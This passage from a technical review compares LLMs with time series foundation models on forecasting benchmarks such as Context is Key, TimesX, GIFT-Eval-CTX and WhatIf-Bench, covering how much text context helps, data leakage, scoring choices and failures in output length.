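Monthly, quarterly and yearly data with short histories suit these models less well, and Ansari and colleagues advise users to try statistical methods on such data too. In their forecasts of 110 components of the German consumer price index, Chronos-2 was about as accurate as AutoARIMA and AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, when it forecast each component separately. Exponential smoothing has only a few parameters to estimate, and a short price series may contain little beyond a level and a trend. Chronos-2 was more accurate than both methods when it forecast related products together, which they could not do.

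A local model is also the better choice when the forecaster already knows the relevant relationship and the TSFM does not use it, as with the 14-hour delay between the river gauges or a quantity known to grow exponentially. For next-day share prices, repeating the last value is about as accurate as using a TSFM and takes almost no computation. Chronos-2 accepts at most 8,192 past values, fewer than the 8,760 in a year of hourly data, so the operator would have to use daily averages or fine-tune the model to capture a yearly cycle.

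## Context is Key: tasks in which text carries part of the answer

Chronos-2 forecast a closed shop's reopening because its input included a column of opening days. Often such information exists only as a sentence in a notice or an email. In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 71 tasks in which a forecaster needs such text.

### A heatwave that never happened

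Most of the tasks start from real records, such as electricity use, road traffic, cash withdrawals and fires in Montreal. Williams and colleagues wrote the text for each task by hand. Eleven people then judged whether it would improve the forecast, and about 95% of their judgements were positive. The text can contain five kinds of information:

- Permanent facts, for example that a series measures solar power, which falls to zero at night.
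- Facts about the past that the history is too short to show, for example that June is usually the busiest month for fires.
- Facts about the future, for example that the building around a cash machine will close for eight days.
- The values of another quantity, for example the power setting of a fan whose speed the forecaster must predict.
- Causes. In one task, the mayor of Montreal plans to end field fires by spraying piles of trash with water, because field fires and trash fires tend to rise and fall together. The right forecast is that field fires will continue as usual.

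One task resembles the grid operator's problem. The history is a city's electricity use, and the text describes a heatwave that begins at 18:00 on 9 October 2012, lasts about three hours and raises consumption to about five times its usual level. Williams and colleagues invented the heatwave and added the surge to a real series.

To solve the task, an LLM has to estimate the usual evening demand from the history and multiply it by five for three hours. It does not have to estimate how much heat raises demand, because the text gives the start, length and size of the effect. In the fan task, the text gives the rule that speed is roughly proportional to the power setting and reaches 3,000 revolutions per minute at full power. A setting of 0.2 therefore gives about 600, and the history is almost unnecessary. Other tasks require the LLM to supply more of the information. For a new solar plant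 in Georgia, the text gives only the location and the fact that the climate is like Alabama's, so the LLM has to supply the pattern of how solar output rises and falls over a day.

### Scoring the hours that matter

A plain average over 24 hours would hide much of an error that lasts only three. Williams and colleagues therefore mark the time steps that the text mainly concerns as a region of interest, $I$, and give them half the weight, however few they are. Their score, the region-of-interest CRPS, is

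$$\text{RCRPS} = \alpha\left[\frac{1}{2|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\text{CRPS}_i + \frac{1}{2|J|}\sum_{i \in J}\text{CRPS}_i + 10\,\text{CRPS}(v, 0)\right]$$

where $J$ contains the other time steps. The factor $\alpha$ puts all tasks on a similar scale. It is 1 divided by the average range of the future values in 25 other versions of the task. In the last term, $v$ is the average amount by which a forecast breaks a limit given in the text.

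Suppose the city normally uses 20 kilowatts in every hour and the heatwave raises this to 100 for three hours, so $\alpha$ is 1/80. The forecasts below are single values, so their CRPS is the absolute error.

| Forecast | Plain average, scaled | RCRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 20 throughout | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Surge to 100, but one hour late | 0.083 | 0.190 |
| Surge to 90 on time, and 2 too high in other hours | 0.038 | 0.075 |

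Ignoring the heatwave scores only 1.5 times as badly on the plain average as forecasting it an hour late, but 2.6 times as badly on the RCRPS.

The heatwave task sets no limits on the forecast values, but the text of a traffic task gives 7.06 as the lowest possible value. If a forecaster predicts 6.06 throughout and the outcome is always 8.06, its CRPS is 2, and the penalty for breaking the limit adds 10 (before scaling). Numerical models never receive the limit, so this penalty can dominate their scores.

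### Results with and without the text

Williams and colleagues prompted the LLMs in two ways. A direct prompt asks for all the future values at once in a fixed format. The other method, LLM Processes, asks for one value at a time and adds each to the prompt. Every forecaster produced 25 forecasts for each of five versions of each task. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | Without text | With text |
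|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, direct prompt | 0.473 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3-70B, one value at a time | 0.311 | 0.236 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 0.441 | 0.274 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, direct prompt | 0.305 | 0.463 |
| Time-LLM | 0.458 | 0.476 |
| Chronos (largest version) | 0.326 | – |
| ARIMA | 0.475 | – |
| Moirai (largest version) | 0.520 | – |

Llama-3.1-405B had about half the error of Chronos when given the text. Without the text, it was much worse than Chronos and about as accurate as ARIMA, so its advantage over Chronos came entirely from the text. This is the clearest evidence so far that a direct LLM forecaster can use contextual knowledge to make numerical forecasts.

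The scores without text are a poor measure of general forecasting skill. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a tiny LLM, has the best of them. Many of the edited futures cannot be predicted from the history, so skill at continuing a series helps little.

The text made some forecasters worse. Time-LLM, one of the backbone methods, gained nothing from it. Williams and colleagues suggest that its trained layers, which had seen only one rigid style of prompt, may not have preserved the LLM's ability to use other language. Chat training also hurt Llama-3-70B, whose score with LLM Processes worsened from 0.236 to 0.539. It had similarly harmed LLaMA-2 in the LLMTime experiments.

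The benefit also depends on the kind of text. When the text gave facts about the future, it cut Llama-3.1-405B's score from 0.392 to 0.075. When it gave causal information, the score fell only from 0.587 to 0.398, not far below Chronos's 0.460. GPT-4o did worse with the text on the causal tasks, where its score rose from 0.504 to 0.858.

### Rare but enormous errors

GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank than Llama-3.1-405B but a much worse average score, because a few of its forecasts were very far off. Williams and colleagues count a forecast as a significant failure if its score is above 5, which roughly means missing the outcome by five times its range. They cap such scores at 5, so the averages understate how large these errors were. When given the text, GPT-4o had 5 significant failures in 355 cases and Llama-3.1-405B had none.

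Those five cases account for 0.07 (5 × 5/355) of GPT-4o's unweighted average of 0.252. Without them, its average would be 0.184, close to Llama's 0.165.

One of GPT-4o's failures came from a task whose text contained the exact rule for the series. Each day's value $x_t$ depended on the three previous days and on a second series $c$, whose values the text also gave:

$$x_t = 0.527c_{t-1} + 1.380c_{t-2} - 0.661c_{t-3} - 0.895x_{t-1} - 0.758x_{t-2} - 0.793x_{t-3}$$

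A few lines of code would solve this task. Forecasting 32 days takes 192 multiplications, and GPT-4o had to do them without showing any working because the prompt allowed it to output only the forecast. The text also gave the size of the noise in scientific notation, which may have contributed to the error. This failure supports Dai and colleagues' proposal to have one component interpret the text and another compute the values.

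Failures also affect the measured benefit of text. Without text, Llama-3.1-405B had nine significant failures, which account for 0.127 of its unweighted average of 0.544. Text lowered that average to 0.165, so up to a third of the improvement came from avoiding failures that a competent numerical model might have avoided without text. As the mutual-information formula implies, a poor forecaster can gain more from text than a good one can.

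Another experiment tested whether GPT-4o checks that information is relevant. The task was to forecast unemployment in an American county, and the text gave figures for a whole state:

| State figures in the text | RCRPS |
|---|---|
| The county's own state, correctly labelled | 0.058 |
| The county's own state, labelled as another state | 0.056 |
| Another state, correctly labelled | 0.197 |
| None | 0.263 |

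The wrong label made no difference. Williams and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o tends to treat any information it receives as useful. Another possible explanation, more favourable to GPT-4o, is that it used the mislabelled figures because they matched the county's history, which was also in the prompt. The experiment covered only five cases.

### Text about real events

In practice, forecasters seldom receive a notice that consumption will be five times its usual level. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimesX, a benchmark built from 190 real series and real text. The series are daily commodity prices, daily exchange rates, and weekly Google searches for topics such as heatwaves and mortgage rates. The text contains a description, dates and upcoming holidays, summaries of related series, and up to ten recent news events.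 Each forecast covers 12 steps and uses only events announced before the first step.

They first compared Context is Key with TimesX. On Context is Key tasks whose text gives facts about the future, Gemini-2.0-Flash with the text was far more accurate than the time series foundation model TimesFM-2.5. Having Gemini write code to edit TimesFM's forecast worked even better. On TimesX the order was reversed, with TimesFM the most accurate and the code-editing method the least. They give a convincing explanation for this. Williams and colleagues made many of the futures in Context is Key by editing a series with code and describing the edit in words, so an LLM that writes code can repeat the edit. The text in TimesX, such as news about oil production, doesn't contain instructions like these.

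These are the errors on TimesX relative to the seasonal naive forecast:

| Forecaster | Relative MASE |
|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0, no text | 0.722 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with text | 0.708 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, with text | 0.650 |
| TimesFM-2.5, no text | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o, with text | 0.643 |
| Average of the TimesFM-2.5 and Gemini forecasts | 0.619 |

The LLMs' large advantage had shrunk to a tie. But all three did better than the TSFMs on CRPS, so the text may have been more useful for estimating uncertainty than for choosing a single value. The simple average in the last row suggests that the LLM and the TSFM make partly different errors.

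News contributed little by itself. Gemini's relative MASE was 0.787 with only a description of the series, and 0.670 once it also had dates and holidays. Adding either news or summaries of related series gave 0.674, while adding both gave 0.650. Dates and holidays provided about 85% of the total improvement, and many numerical models can take these as ordinary input columns. Even with all the text, Gemini only matched a TSFM that had no text.

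TimesFM-2.5 beat all three LLMs in 10 of the 12 groups of search terms. All three beat it on searches related to shopping, where holidays matter, and on exchange rates and three groups of industrial materials and metals. Liu and colleagues attribute the LLMs' advantage on prices to news about government policy. That is plausible, but Moirai-2.0, which had no news, also beat TimesFM-2.5 on all four groups of prices, so some of the difference must come from a weakness of TimesFM on such series.

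Better text can still improve forecasts. When Liu and colleagues replaced the news in an older benchmark, Time-MMD, with events from their own search system, Gemini's relative MASE fell from 0.906 to 0.840 on the same series.

### Text written to be useful

Poor text could also explain why numerical models with an added text input often fail to beat models without one. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* that most datasets match series with articles from the web, and nobody checks whether the articles help with forecasting.

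Instead, they had Llama-3.3-70B write the text. For each stretch of a real series, they gave it the past and future values and asked for a plausible scenario that would help predict the change. GPT-5.2 then forecast the future with and without the scenario, and they kept the cases in which the scenario improved the forecast's CRPS. The resulting collection, CAF-7M, has about 7.4 million training examples and 904 test examples.

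This selection can let useless scenarios through, because random variation alone would make forecasts look better with them about half the time. But the scenarios that passed with GPT-5.2 also helped other LLMs, especially larger ones, which would not happen by chance alone.

Zheng and colleagues then trained DoubleCast, a version of Chronos with extra attention layers. An LLM, Qwen3-14B, processes the text and passes vectors to these layers, while Chronos's decoder still produces the forecast. DoubleCast consistently beat the original Chronos and performed about as well as the best prompted LLMs while using much less compute, so a forecaster can benefit from text without having an LLM write the numbers.

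Why the training worked is less clear. Because of the cost, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check only the test examples, so DoubleCast learned to use text from millions of unverified training scenarios. This casts some doubt on the claim that verification is the key.

A scenario written with knowledge of the future also shows only that a model can use informative text, not how often real text is informative. To address this, Zheng and colleagues used an existing benchmark from ChatTime's developers, on which DoubleCast beat both its numerical rivals and the leading models that use text. Most of the text in that benchmark comes from templates filled with facts such as the weather and the date, which Chronos-2 could take as covariates.

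### Reasoning about the text

The evidence so far is mixed on whether LLMs forecast better when they reason before answering, though reasoning ought to help them work out what an event means for a series. On TimesX, Liu and colleagues found no clear advantage over plain LLMs for three models that reason before answering, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They describe this as an early experiment, and it used only forecasts from after January 2025.

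Yang (2025), in *Context information can be more important than reasoning for time series forecasting*, tested several reasoning prompts on GPT-4o-mini. A plain prompt that named the quantity and the dates did about as well as the best of them. One reasoning prompt asked the model to forecast the trend, the seasonal pattern and the short-term variation separately and add the results. GPT-4o-mini often failed to subtract one component before estimating the next, so its total was two or three times what it should have been. For example, if a shop gets about 20 visits a day, counting that level three times gives a forecast of 60.

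The title of Yang's paper claims more than the experiment can show. The results show that instructions to reason added little, but they do not measure the value of the context, because every prompt included the quantity and the dates.

Training an LLM to use context may work better than instructing it to. In *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter LLM called CastReasoner on worked examples from four larger LLMs, then rewarded it for accurate forecasts. CastReasoner receives a Chronos-2 forecast, covariates, calendar information and facts about the domain. It must identify which facts matter and when, then decide whether to keep, revise or replace the forecast. They report lower errors than other methods on eight datasets, including electricity demand and air quality. Removing or disrupting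 the written reasoning increased the errors, but this would happen to almost any LLM that has learned to answer only after reasoning.

### Remembering what happened

Leakage could also explain some of the LLMs' good scores. If the outcomes were in an LLM's training data, a prompt that names the series and its dates makes it easier for the LLM to reproduce them, and the resulting accuracy can be mistaken for skill at using context.

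Liu and colleagues tested for this with 120 series of Google searches. They kept the prompts the same and compared forecasts from before and after June 2024, when the two LLMs' training data ended.

| Forecaster | Relative MASE before | Relative MASE after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 |

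The TSFMs' errors rose by less than 2%, so the later period was not much harder to forecast, but the LLMs' errors rose by 12% or more. Gemini's error was 9% lower than TimesFM's before the cutoff and 4% higher after it, so testing only on old data would have led to the wrong choice between them.

The LLMs need not have memorised the weekly figures. One series counts searches for volcanic eruptions, and an LLM trained on text about an eruption can estimate when the searches peaked. Some of the increase may also come from an LLM's general knowledge going out of date after the cutoff. The cause doesn't matter to someone choosing a forecaster, since every real forecast is for a time after the training data ended.

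Memory explains much less of the improvement in Context is Key. The largest gains came from tasks with facts about the future, and many of those tasks have edited outcomes, such as a heatwave that never happened, which an LLM cannot have memorized. Memorization is more of a concern for the unedited series. Williams and colleagues used recent data where they could, and in 16 of the 71 tasks they tried to prevent memorization from helping by adding random noise with a standard deviation 3% as large as that of the series. This noise has only 0.09% of the series' variance, so an LLM that remembered the original values would still forecast almost perfectly. Some of the LLMs they tried did answer the direct prompt by reciting forecasting datasets from memory.

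The LLMs could not have memorized the outcomes in the main TimesX results, because every forecast begins on or after 1 July 2024. Their remaining advantage consists of a near tie between GPT-4o and TimesFM-2.5, better scores on prices and shopping, and a 4% lower error than TimesFM when LLM and TSFM forecasts are averaged.

Even these gains may be slightly overstated. The system that collected the news looked for events that could explain peaks in each series. Suppose a company announces in August that it will launch a product in September. The announcement is more likely to be in the collection if searches did jump in September, so its presence hints at the jump. A forecaster working in August would have to pick it out from all the other announcements.

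Tests after the cutoff also need enough new data. When Liu and colleagues finished TimesX, only about 13 monthly values had appeared since the LLMs' training ended, so they left out monthly and quarterly series. That excludes unemployment, inflation and economic growth, which an LLM is especially likely to remember because newspapers report them in detail.

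## GIFT-Eval-CTX: frontier models with and without knowledge of the future

News added little to the forecasts on TimesX, perhaps because it contained little useful information or because the LLMs could not turn it into numbers. GIFT-Eval-CTX, which Liu and colleagues at Salesforce published in October 2026, rules out the first explanation by taking its context from the outcome. Two LLMs, Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), forecast each series once from its history alone and once with this context added. The history-only forecasts also show how well recent LLMs do without context.

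### Windows that numerical models get wrong

The benchmark consists of 10,000 windows, each containing a stretch of history and the values that followed. They come from the test portions of 20 GIFT-Eval datasets, which cover electricity use, road traffic, solar power and the load on data-centre machines, among other subjects. About two thirds of the windows have short horizons of 30 to 60 steps. Most medium horizons are 480 steps, and most long ones are 720.

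Liu and colleagues wanted windows where context could improve the forecast, so they ran leading TSFMs on each candidate window and kept it only if every model's average error was at least a tenth of the range of the future values. In the scoring example, the model's errors on the hot day averaged 3 gigawatts and demand ranged from 24 to 46, so that day would pass with a ratio of 3/22 = 0.136.

Pure noise would also pass the filter. If the future is normally distributed noise, the best forecast is its mean, which has an average absolute error of 0.80 standard deviations. A run of 48 such values spans about 4.5 standard deviations, so the ratio of error to range is about 0.18. The filter can therefore keep windows that no method could forecast from history alone.

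### One effect record

LLM agents with access to both the history and the future proposed descriptions of each window in a fixed format. Macro effects give the trend, cycle, and lowest and highest values over the whole horizon. Micro effects describe local excursions (temporary departures), mean shifts (moves to a lasting new level) and seasonal changes. Code checked the proposals against the actual values and computed the numbers. Another agent studied the series before receiving the proposals, then accepted, corrected or rejected them.

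The records express a level $v$ relative to the lowest and highest values in the history:

$$\ell(v) = 100\,\frac{v - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Suppose hourly demand ranged from 20 to 40 gigawatts in the history, and a 48-hour forecast starts at midnight before a hot day. The record might contain:

```
macro
  trend        flat, whole horizon
  seasonality  period 24, waveform follow_history
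  level_range  10 to 130
micro
  family       excursion
  subtype      sustained
  direction    up
  start, end   11, 18
  intensity    130
```

An intensity of 130 means a peak of 20 + 1.3 × 20 = 46 gigawatts. The start and end include the last hour before the rise and the first hour after the recovery. Two quite different forecasts fit this record:

| Hour | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | Average error |
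|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 35 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 35 | 3.9 |
| Usual shape, 6 higher | 35 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 46 | 44 | 42 | 35 | 0.9 |
| Constant 46 | 35 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 35 | 2.4 |
| Actual | 35 | 39 | 43 | 46 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 36 | – |

The record gives the height of the excursion but not its shape, which the forecaster has to work out from the history. It also doesn't give the cause or mention heat or electricity. Because the prompts also omit dates and the name of the series, an LLM can make little use of its knowledge of the world.

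### Scores from history alone

These are the errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast:

| Forecaster | Effects given? | Overall | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | No | 0.780 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 |
| Moirai-2 | No | 0.782 | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 |
| Chronos-2 | No | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 |
| Toto-2 | No | 0.798 | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.953 | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 |
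| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 1.109 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.565 | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 0.781 | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| MoiraiAgent | Yes | 0.497 | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 |

When forecasting from history alone, both LLMs did worse than all four TSFMs at every horizon. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol was 5% better than repeating the last season's values, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 11% worse.

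The LLMs lost even though the filter favoured them. Suppose two equally good forecasters each have an error of 5% of the range on half of all windows and 15% on the other half, independently of each other. If a benchmark keeps only the windows on which the first forecaster's error was 15%, that forecaster will average 15% and the other 10%. A filter on TSFM errors likewise favours LLMs, and it also favours the seasonal naive forecast that all the scores are relative to. (The bias is smaller in practice, because forecasters tend to struggle with the same windows.)

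This is good evidence for Dai and colleagues' claim about generative knowledge. When given no names or dates, two LLMs from mid-2026 continued these series less accurately than far smaller models trained on numbers. However, the prompts restricted the LLMs, which had to reply with the finished list and could not run code.

Small differences in the overall scores mean little because each of the 78 groups of windows has the same weight, even though three groups contain a single window and the electricity dataset supplies 2,393 windows in seven groups.

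### Losing count

At the longer horizons, the LLMs' scores reflect both forecasting errors and outputs of the wrong length. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number of values in only 38.9% of its medium-horizon outputs and 40.5% of its long-horizon outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 2.3% and 1.2%. Liu and colleagues cut off surplus values and padded outputs that were too short. They report one set of rates for each LLM, so it is unclear whether outputs had the wrong length more often with the effects or without them.

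Correcting the length does not correct the timing. If an LLM skips an hour early in its output, every later value is an hour out of place. For a smooth daily cycle that rises and falls by $A$ around its mean, a slip of $k$ hours causes an average error of

$$\frac{4A}{\pi}\,\sin\frac{\pi k}{24}$$

If demand swings between 20 and 40 gigawatts, $A$ is 10, and the error is 1.7 gigawatts for a one-hour shift and 4.9 for a three-hour shift. A flat line at the mean has an error of $2A/\pi$, or 6.4. An otherwise perfect forecast that is shifted by more than four hours therefore scores worse than a flat line.

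On short horizons, both LLMs returned the right number of values at least 99.8% of the time, so miscounting had almost no effect on their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was still 11% to 15% higher than the TSFMs', and Claude Opus 4.8's was 26% to 31% higher.

At medium horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap grew to between 32% and 35%. Miscounting probably contributed, but LLM forecasts can also deteriorate quickly when there are few values to count. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) scored 12-step forecasts at several points along the horizon. Over the first three steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had a MASE of 0.367, better than TimesFM-2.5's 0.453. Over all 12 steps it was worse, at 1.043 against 0.939. The paper attributes this to LLMs' tendency to start at a reasonable level and then add a spurious trend.

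The prompts asked for a bare list of numbers. Asking for the step number beside each value might be an easy way to fix part of the counting problem, because it could help an LLM keep count. Liu and colleagues repeated the length requirement at the end of the prompt but did not report testing numbered output.

### Turning effects into numbers

The effects reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall error by 41% and Claude Opus 4.8's by 30%. Both gained most on short horizons, where their errors fell by 51% and 44%. On long horizons the reductions were 25% and 5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 still did worse than the seasonal naive forecast, even with a description of the outcome.

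Some effects were much easier to use than others. The table below groups the windows by the kinds of Micro effect they contain and compares forecasts made without effects to those made with only Micro effects. A window with several kinds of effect counts in the group for each kind.

| Window contains | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | MoiraiAgent, without | MoiraiAgent, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
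| Mean shift | 0.890 | 0.294 | 0.780 | 0.283 |
| Excursion | 0.930 | 0.642 | 0.770 | 0.550 |
| Seasonal change | 0.975 | 0.914 | 0.796 | 0.728 |

The definitions of intensity explain much of the order. For a mean shift, the intensity is the median of the new level. The median is the constant with the lowest average absolute error, which is what MASE measures, so the record practically contains the best flat forecast for that stretch. For a single excursion, the intensity gives only the highest or lowest point. For most seasonal changes, it gives the height of a cycle, and the forecaster has to redraw every cycle at that height while keeping the timing right. On long horizons, information about seasonal changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error from 1.070 to 1.119.

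(The benchmark has little to offer on other seasonal changes. Of the 3,117 it contains, 2,391 are changes in the size of a cycle, and only 53 are changes in its length or timing.)

Micro effects alone reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall error from 0.953 to 0.650, while Macro effects alone reduced it to 0.780. At long horizons, Macro effects alone hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol and did not help MoiraiAgent. Far more 720-step trajectories than 48-step ones fit the same trend, cycle and range.

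Micro effects halved GPT-5.6 Sol's error inside the labelled intervals. They also reduced the error outside the intervals by 10%, partly because a correct level at the end of one event helps with what follows. Long horizons were again an exception, with the error outside the intervals rising from 1.062 to 1.101.

### What code fixes and what it flattens

MoiraiAgent, which Salesforce described in a January 2026 article of the same name, had the lowest error at every horizon. An LLM plans the forecast and chooses among tools. The system can trim the history to the period after a lasting change, remove a one-off anomaly, or adjust a numerical forecast for a coming event. For series without context, a small LLM picks one of three TSFMs. On the original GIFT-Eval, this version had a relative MASE of 0.689, compared with 0.698 for the best of the three TSFMs alone.

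For GIFT-Eval-CTX, Moirai-2 supplies a complete forecast, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs the system, writes code to shift, rescale or redraw parts of it until they match the effects. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore works as an editor, one of the roles that are hard to classify as inside or outside the numerical loop.

Starting from a finished forecast ensured that every output had the right length. Code also made the arithmetic more reliable. With a tolerance of five points on the normalised scale, or 1 gigawatt in the example above, MoiraiAgent matched every stated intensity in 93% of windows. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 82% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 41%. Claude Opus 4.8 also went outside the stated range in 40% of windows, although its prompt gave the limits in the original units. Liu and colleagues had added these limits because LLMs sometimes made conversion mistakes.

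The tools made little difference on short horizons, where MoiraiAgent's error was only 5% lower than when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the numbers itself, compared with 14% on medium horizons and 23% on long ones. So a direct LLM forecaster that knows what will happen and only has to write about 50 values does almost as well as one that edits a TSFM's forecast. The results on longer horizons support Dai and colleagues' advice against having the LLM write the numbers itself, but they don't show whether the code or the TSFM matters more. That would require testing GPT-5.6 Sol with code but no TSFM.

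Editing by code can also remove real detail. In a series from a computing service, MoiraiAgent replaced two long excursions with plateaus, like the constant 46 in the earlier example. MASE improved from 0.389 to 0.224, but the fluctuations within the excursions disappeared. In another series, it drew a recovery as an almost straight line, and the score also improved. An operator who needs to know how fast demand will climb from one hour to the next would lose that information.

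MASE can also penalise a more realistic forecast. For one electricity series, Moirai-2's forecast faded into a nearly flat line. The effects included the onset of a steady cycle, and MoiraiAgent kept the cycle going, but its MASE rose from 0.933 to 1.052. As the slip calculation shows, a cycle with the right shape but the wrong timing can have a larger average error than a flat line.

### A test built around the numerical models' errors

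A Micro effect had to be a true description, and the checking code accepted it only where the average of leading TSFM forecasts was substantially wrong. Each label therefore also marks a place where a typical TSFM forecast needs correcting, which is especially useful to MoiraiAgent because it starts from such a forecast.

The history-only scores show the same selection effect. Moirai-2's relative MASE was 0.876 inside the labelled intervals and 0.687 outside them. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 15% higher than Moirai-2's inside the intervals and 30% higher outside. Because the labels select stretches where TSFMs did badly and leave those where they did well, the 15% figure probably understates the LLM's disadvantage and the 30% figure probably overstates it.

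No forecaster has labels like these beforehand. Of the 23,476 Micro effects, 10,625 are impulses, meaning single sharp peaks or troughs. Some have causes known in advance, such as a scheduled server backup, but for many others nobody could have known both the timing and the size. The 41% reduction is therefore much closer to an upper limit than to the benefit an operator should expect from news or weather reports.

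The TSFMs never received the effects, so the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.565 and TimesFM-3's 0.780 mainly measures the value of knowing the outcome. Liu and colleagues state that finding and checking facts about the future is a separate task, and that their benchmark tests only whether a forecaster can turn given facts into a trajectory.

Even for that purpose, the experiment lacks an important control. The effects are already machine-readable, so a short script could apply them to Moirai-2's forecast without an LLM. The script could first move any value outside the stated range to the nearest limit, which can never increase an error because every actual value lies within the range. It could then set each mean shift to its stated level. Until someone tries this, the results show that LLMs can do the conversion, but not that the conversion requires an LLM.

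Salesforce built the benchmark as well as Moirai-2 and MoiraiAgent, so outside tests are useful. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) compared forecasting systems on 25 datasets with events and other context. MoiraiAgent had an average MASE of 0.896, compared with 0.991 for Chronos, but Chronos had a slightly better average rank (7.85 against 8.23). This suggests that MoiraiAgent's advantage came from large improvements on some datasets. The paper's own agent came first, with an average MASE of 0.828.

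### When numerical models also know the future

*WhatIf-Bench*, also from October 2026, gives the same future information to both kinds of model. Its series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. During each event, one or more covariates change and affect the target by a fixed rule. LLMs receive the history of events and the covariates' future values as text. Skill is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than the error of a forecast that repeats the last value.

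| Forecaster | Skill, all tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% |
| t0-gamma (TSFM) | 64.5% |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 50.8% |

Here the LLMs won without having more information than the other forecasters, even though the probabilistic scoring put them at a disadvantage because they gave only a median. Claude Opus 4.8, which did worse than repeating the last season on GIFT-Eval-CTX, was the most accurate forecaster when the history contained examples of the covariates' effects. This is the best evidence so far against a general rule that LLMs should not compute forecasts.

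GIFT-Eval-CTX may understate what these LLMs can do, because Liu and colleagues ran them at medium reasoning effort. On WhatIf-Bench, switching from medium to high effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill from 58.2% to 70.0%, although Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about two points.

The LLMs were much less reliable when the covariates took values outside their historical range. Claude Opus 4.8's skill was 84.8% when the next event repeated an earlier one and 50.3% when it did not. With five covariates at unfamiliar values, its skill was 19%, below t0-gamma's 27%. Every other model also did worse on unfamiliar values. The LLMs were also very slow. Claude Opus 4.8 took 270 seconds per series, while t0-gamma took 0.04 seconds.

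### Newer models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no GIFT-Eval-CTX scores for LLMs released after GPT-5.6 Sol. Studies from November 2026 tested some newer models on other series. In *Aligned, Conflicting, or Unspecified?*, Wang, Nan and Li (2026) gave models 96 past values of a temperature, a price or a Wikipedia page's daily views and asked for the next 12. They sorted the windows into three groups by whether an accompanying text agreed with the recent trend, contradicted it or gave no direction. The table shows the range of relative MASE across the three groups when the models did not receive the text.

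| Forecaster | Relative MASE, no text |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.64–0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71–0.72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.72–0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.74–0.78 |
| DoubleCast | 0.71–0.80 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had a lower error than DoubleCast, the version of Chronos with a text input, in all three groups. No direct LLM forecaster did as well in the history-only part of GIFT-Eval-CTX, but the two tests are not comparable. Wang and colleagues used only 12-step horizons, chose windows with a strong recent trend, and did not include Chronos-2 or TimesFM.

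Real text helped far less than effect records taken from the outcome. It reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's error by 1% to 4%, depending on the group. In 165 temperature windows, an official weather discussion predicted a change against the recent trend, and adding that passage raised GPT-6.1 Sol's relative MASE from 0.290 to 0.360. Across the models that Wang and colleagues tested, such passages turned more forecasts in the right direction than in the wrong one, but some revisions were far too large. A weather discussion is itself a forecast, and it seldom gives the exact peak and hours that an effect record contains.

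LLMs can also forecast a type of series well when they know its usual course. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the training curves of AI systems from the first 20% of each run. On pretraining loss curves, Claude Opus 5 reduced the error by 70% compared with repeating the last value. GPT-5.6 Sol and the best curve-fitting method both reduced it by 66%, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 reduced it by at most 46%. The LLMs were given each run's settings, description and code as well as its history, though the description and code did not consistently help on loss curves. These curves usually fall steeply and then level off, and an LLM that has learned this from text about machine learning has something close to generative knowledge of that one kind of series.

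Smaller open-weight LLMs are still very poor direct forecasters. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (September 2026) reported relative MASEs of 8.5 for Qwen3.6-27B and 10.0 for Gemma-4-26B, even with context in the prompt. Chronos-2 scored 0.73, and forecasting zero at every step scored 4.6. Errors this large suggest that some outputs were on the wrong scale or otherwise broken.

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, which is stronger than the models in the table above, but only as an agent that could call TSFMs. None of the November studies required a newer LLM to write hundreds of values by itself, so it is unknown whether these models still write the wrong number of values.

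## Four ways to join an LLM to a numerical model

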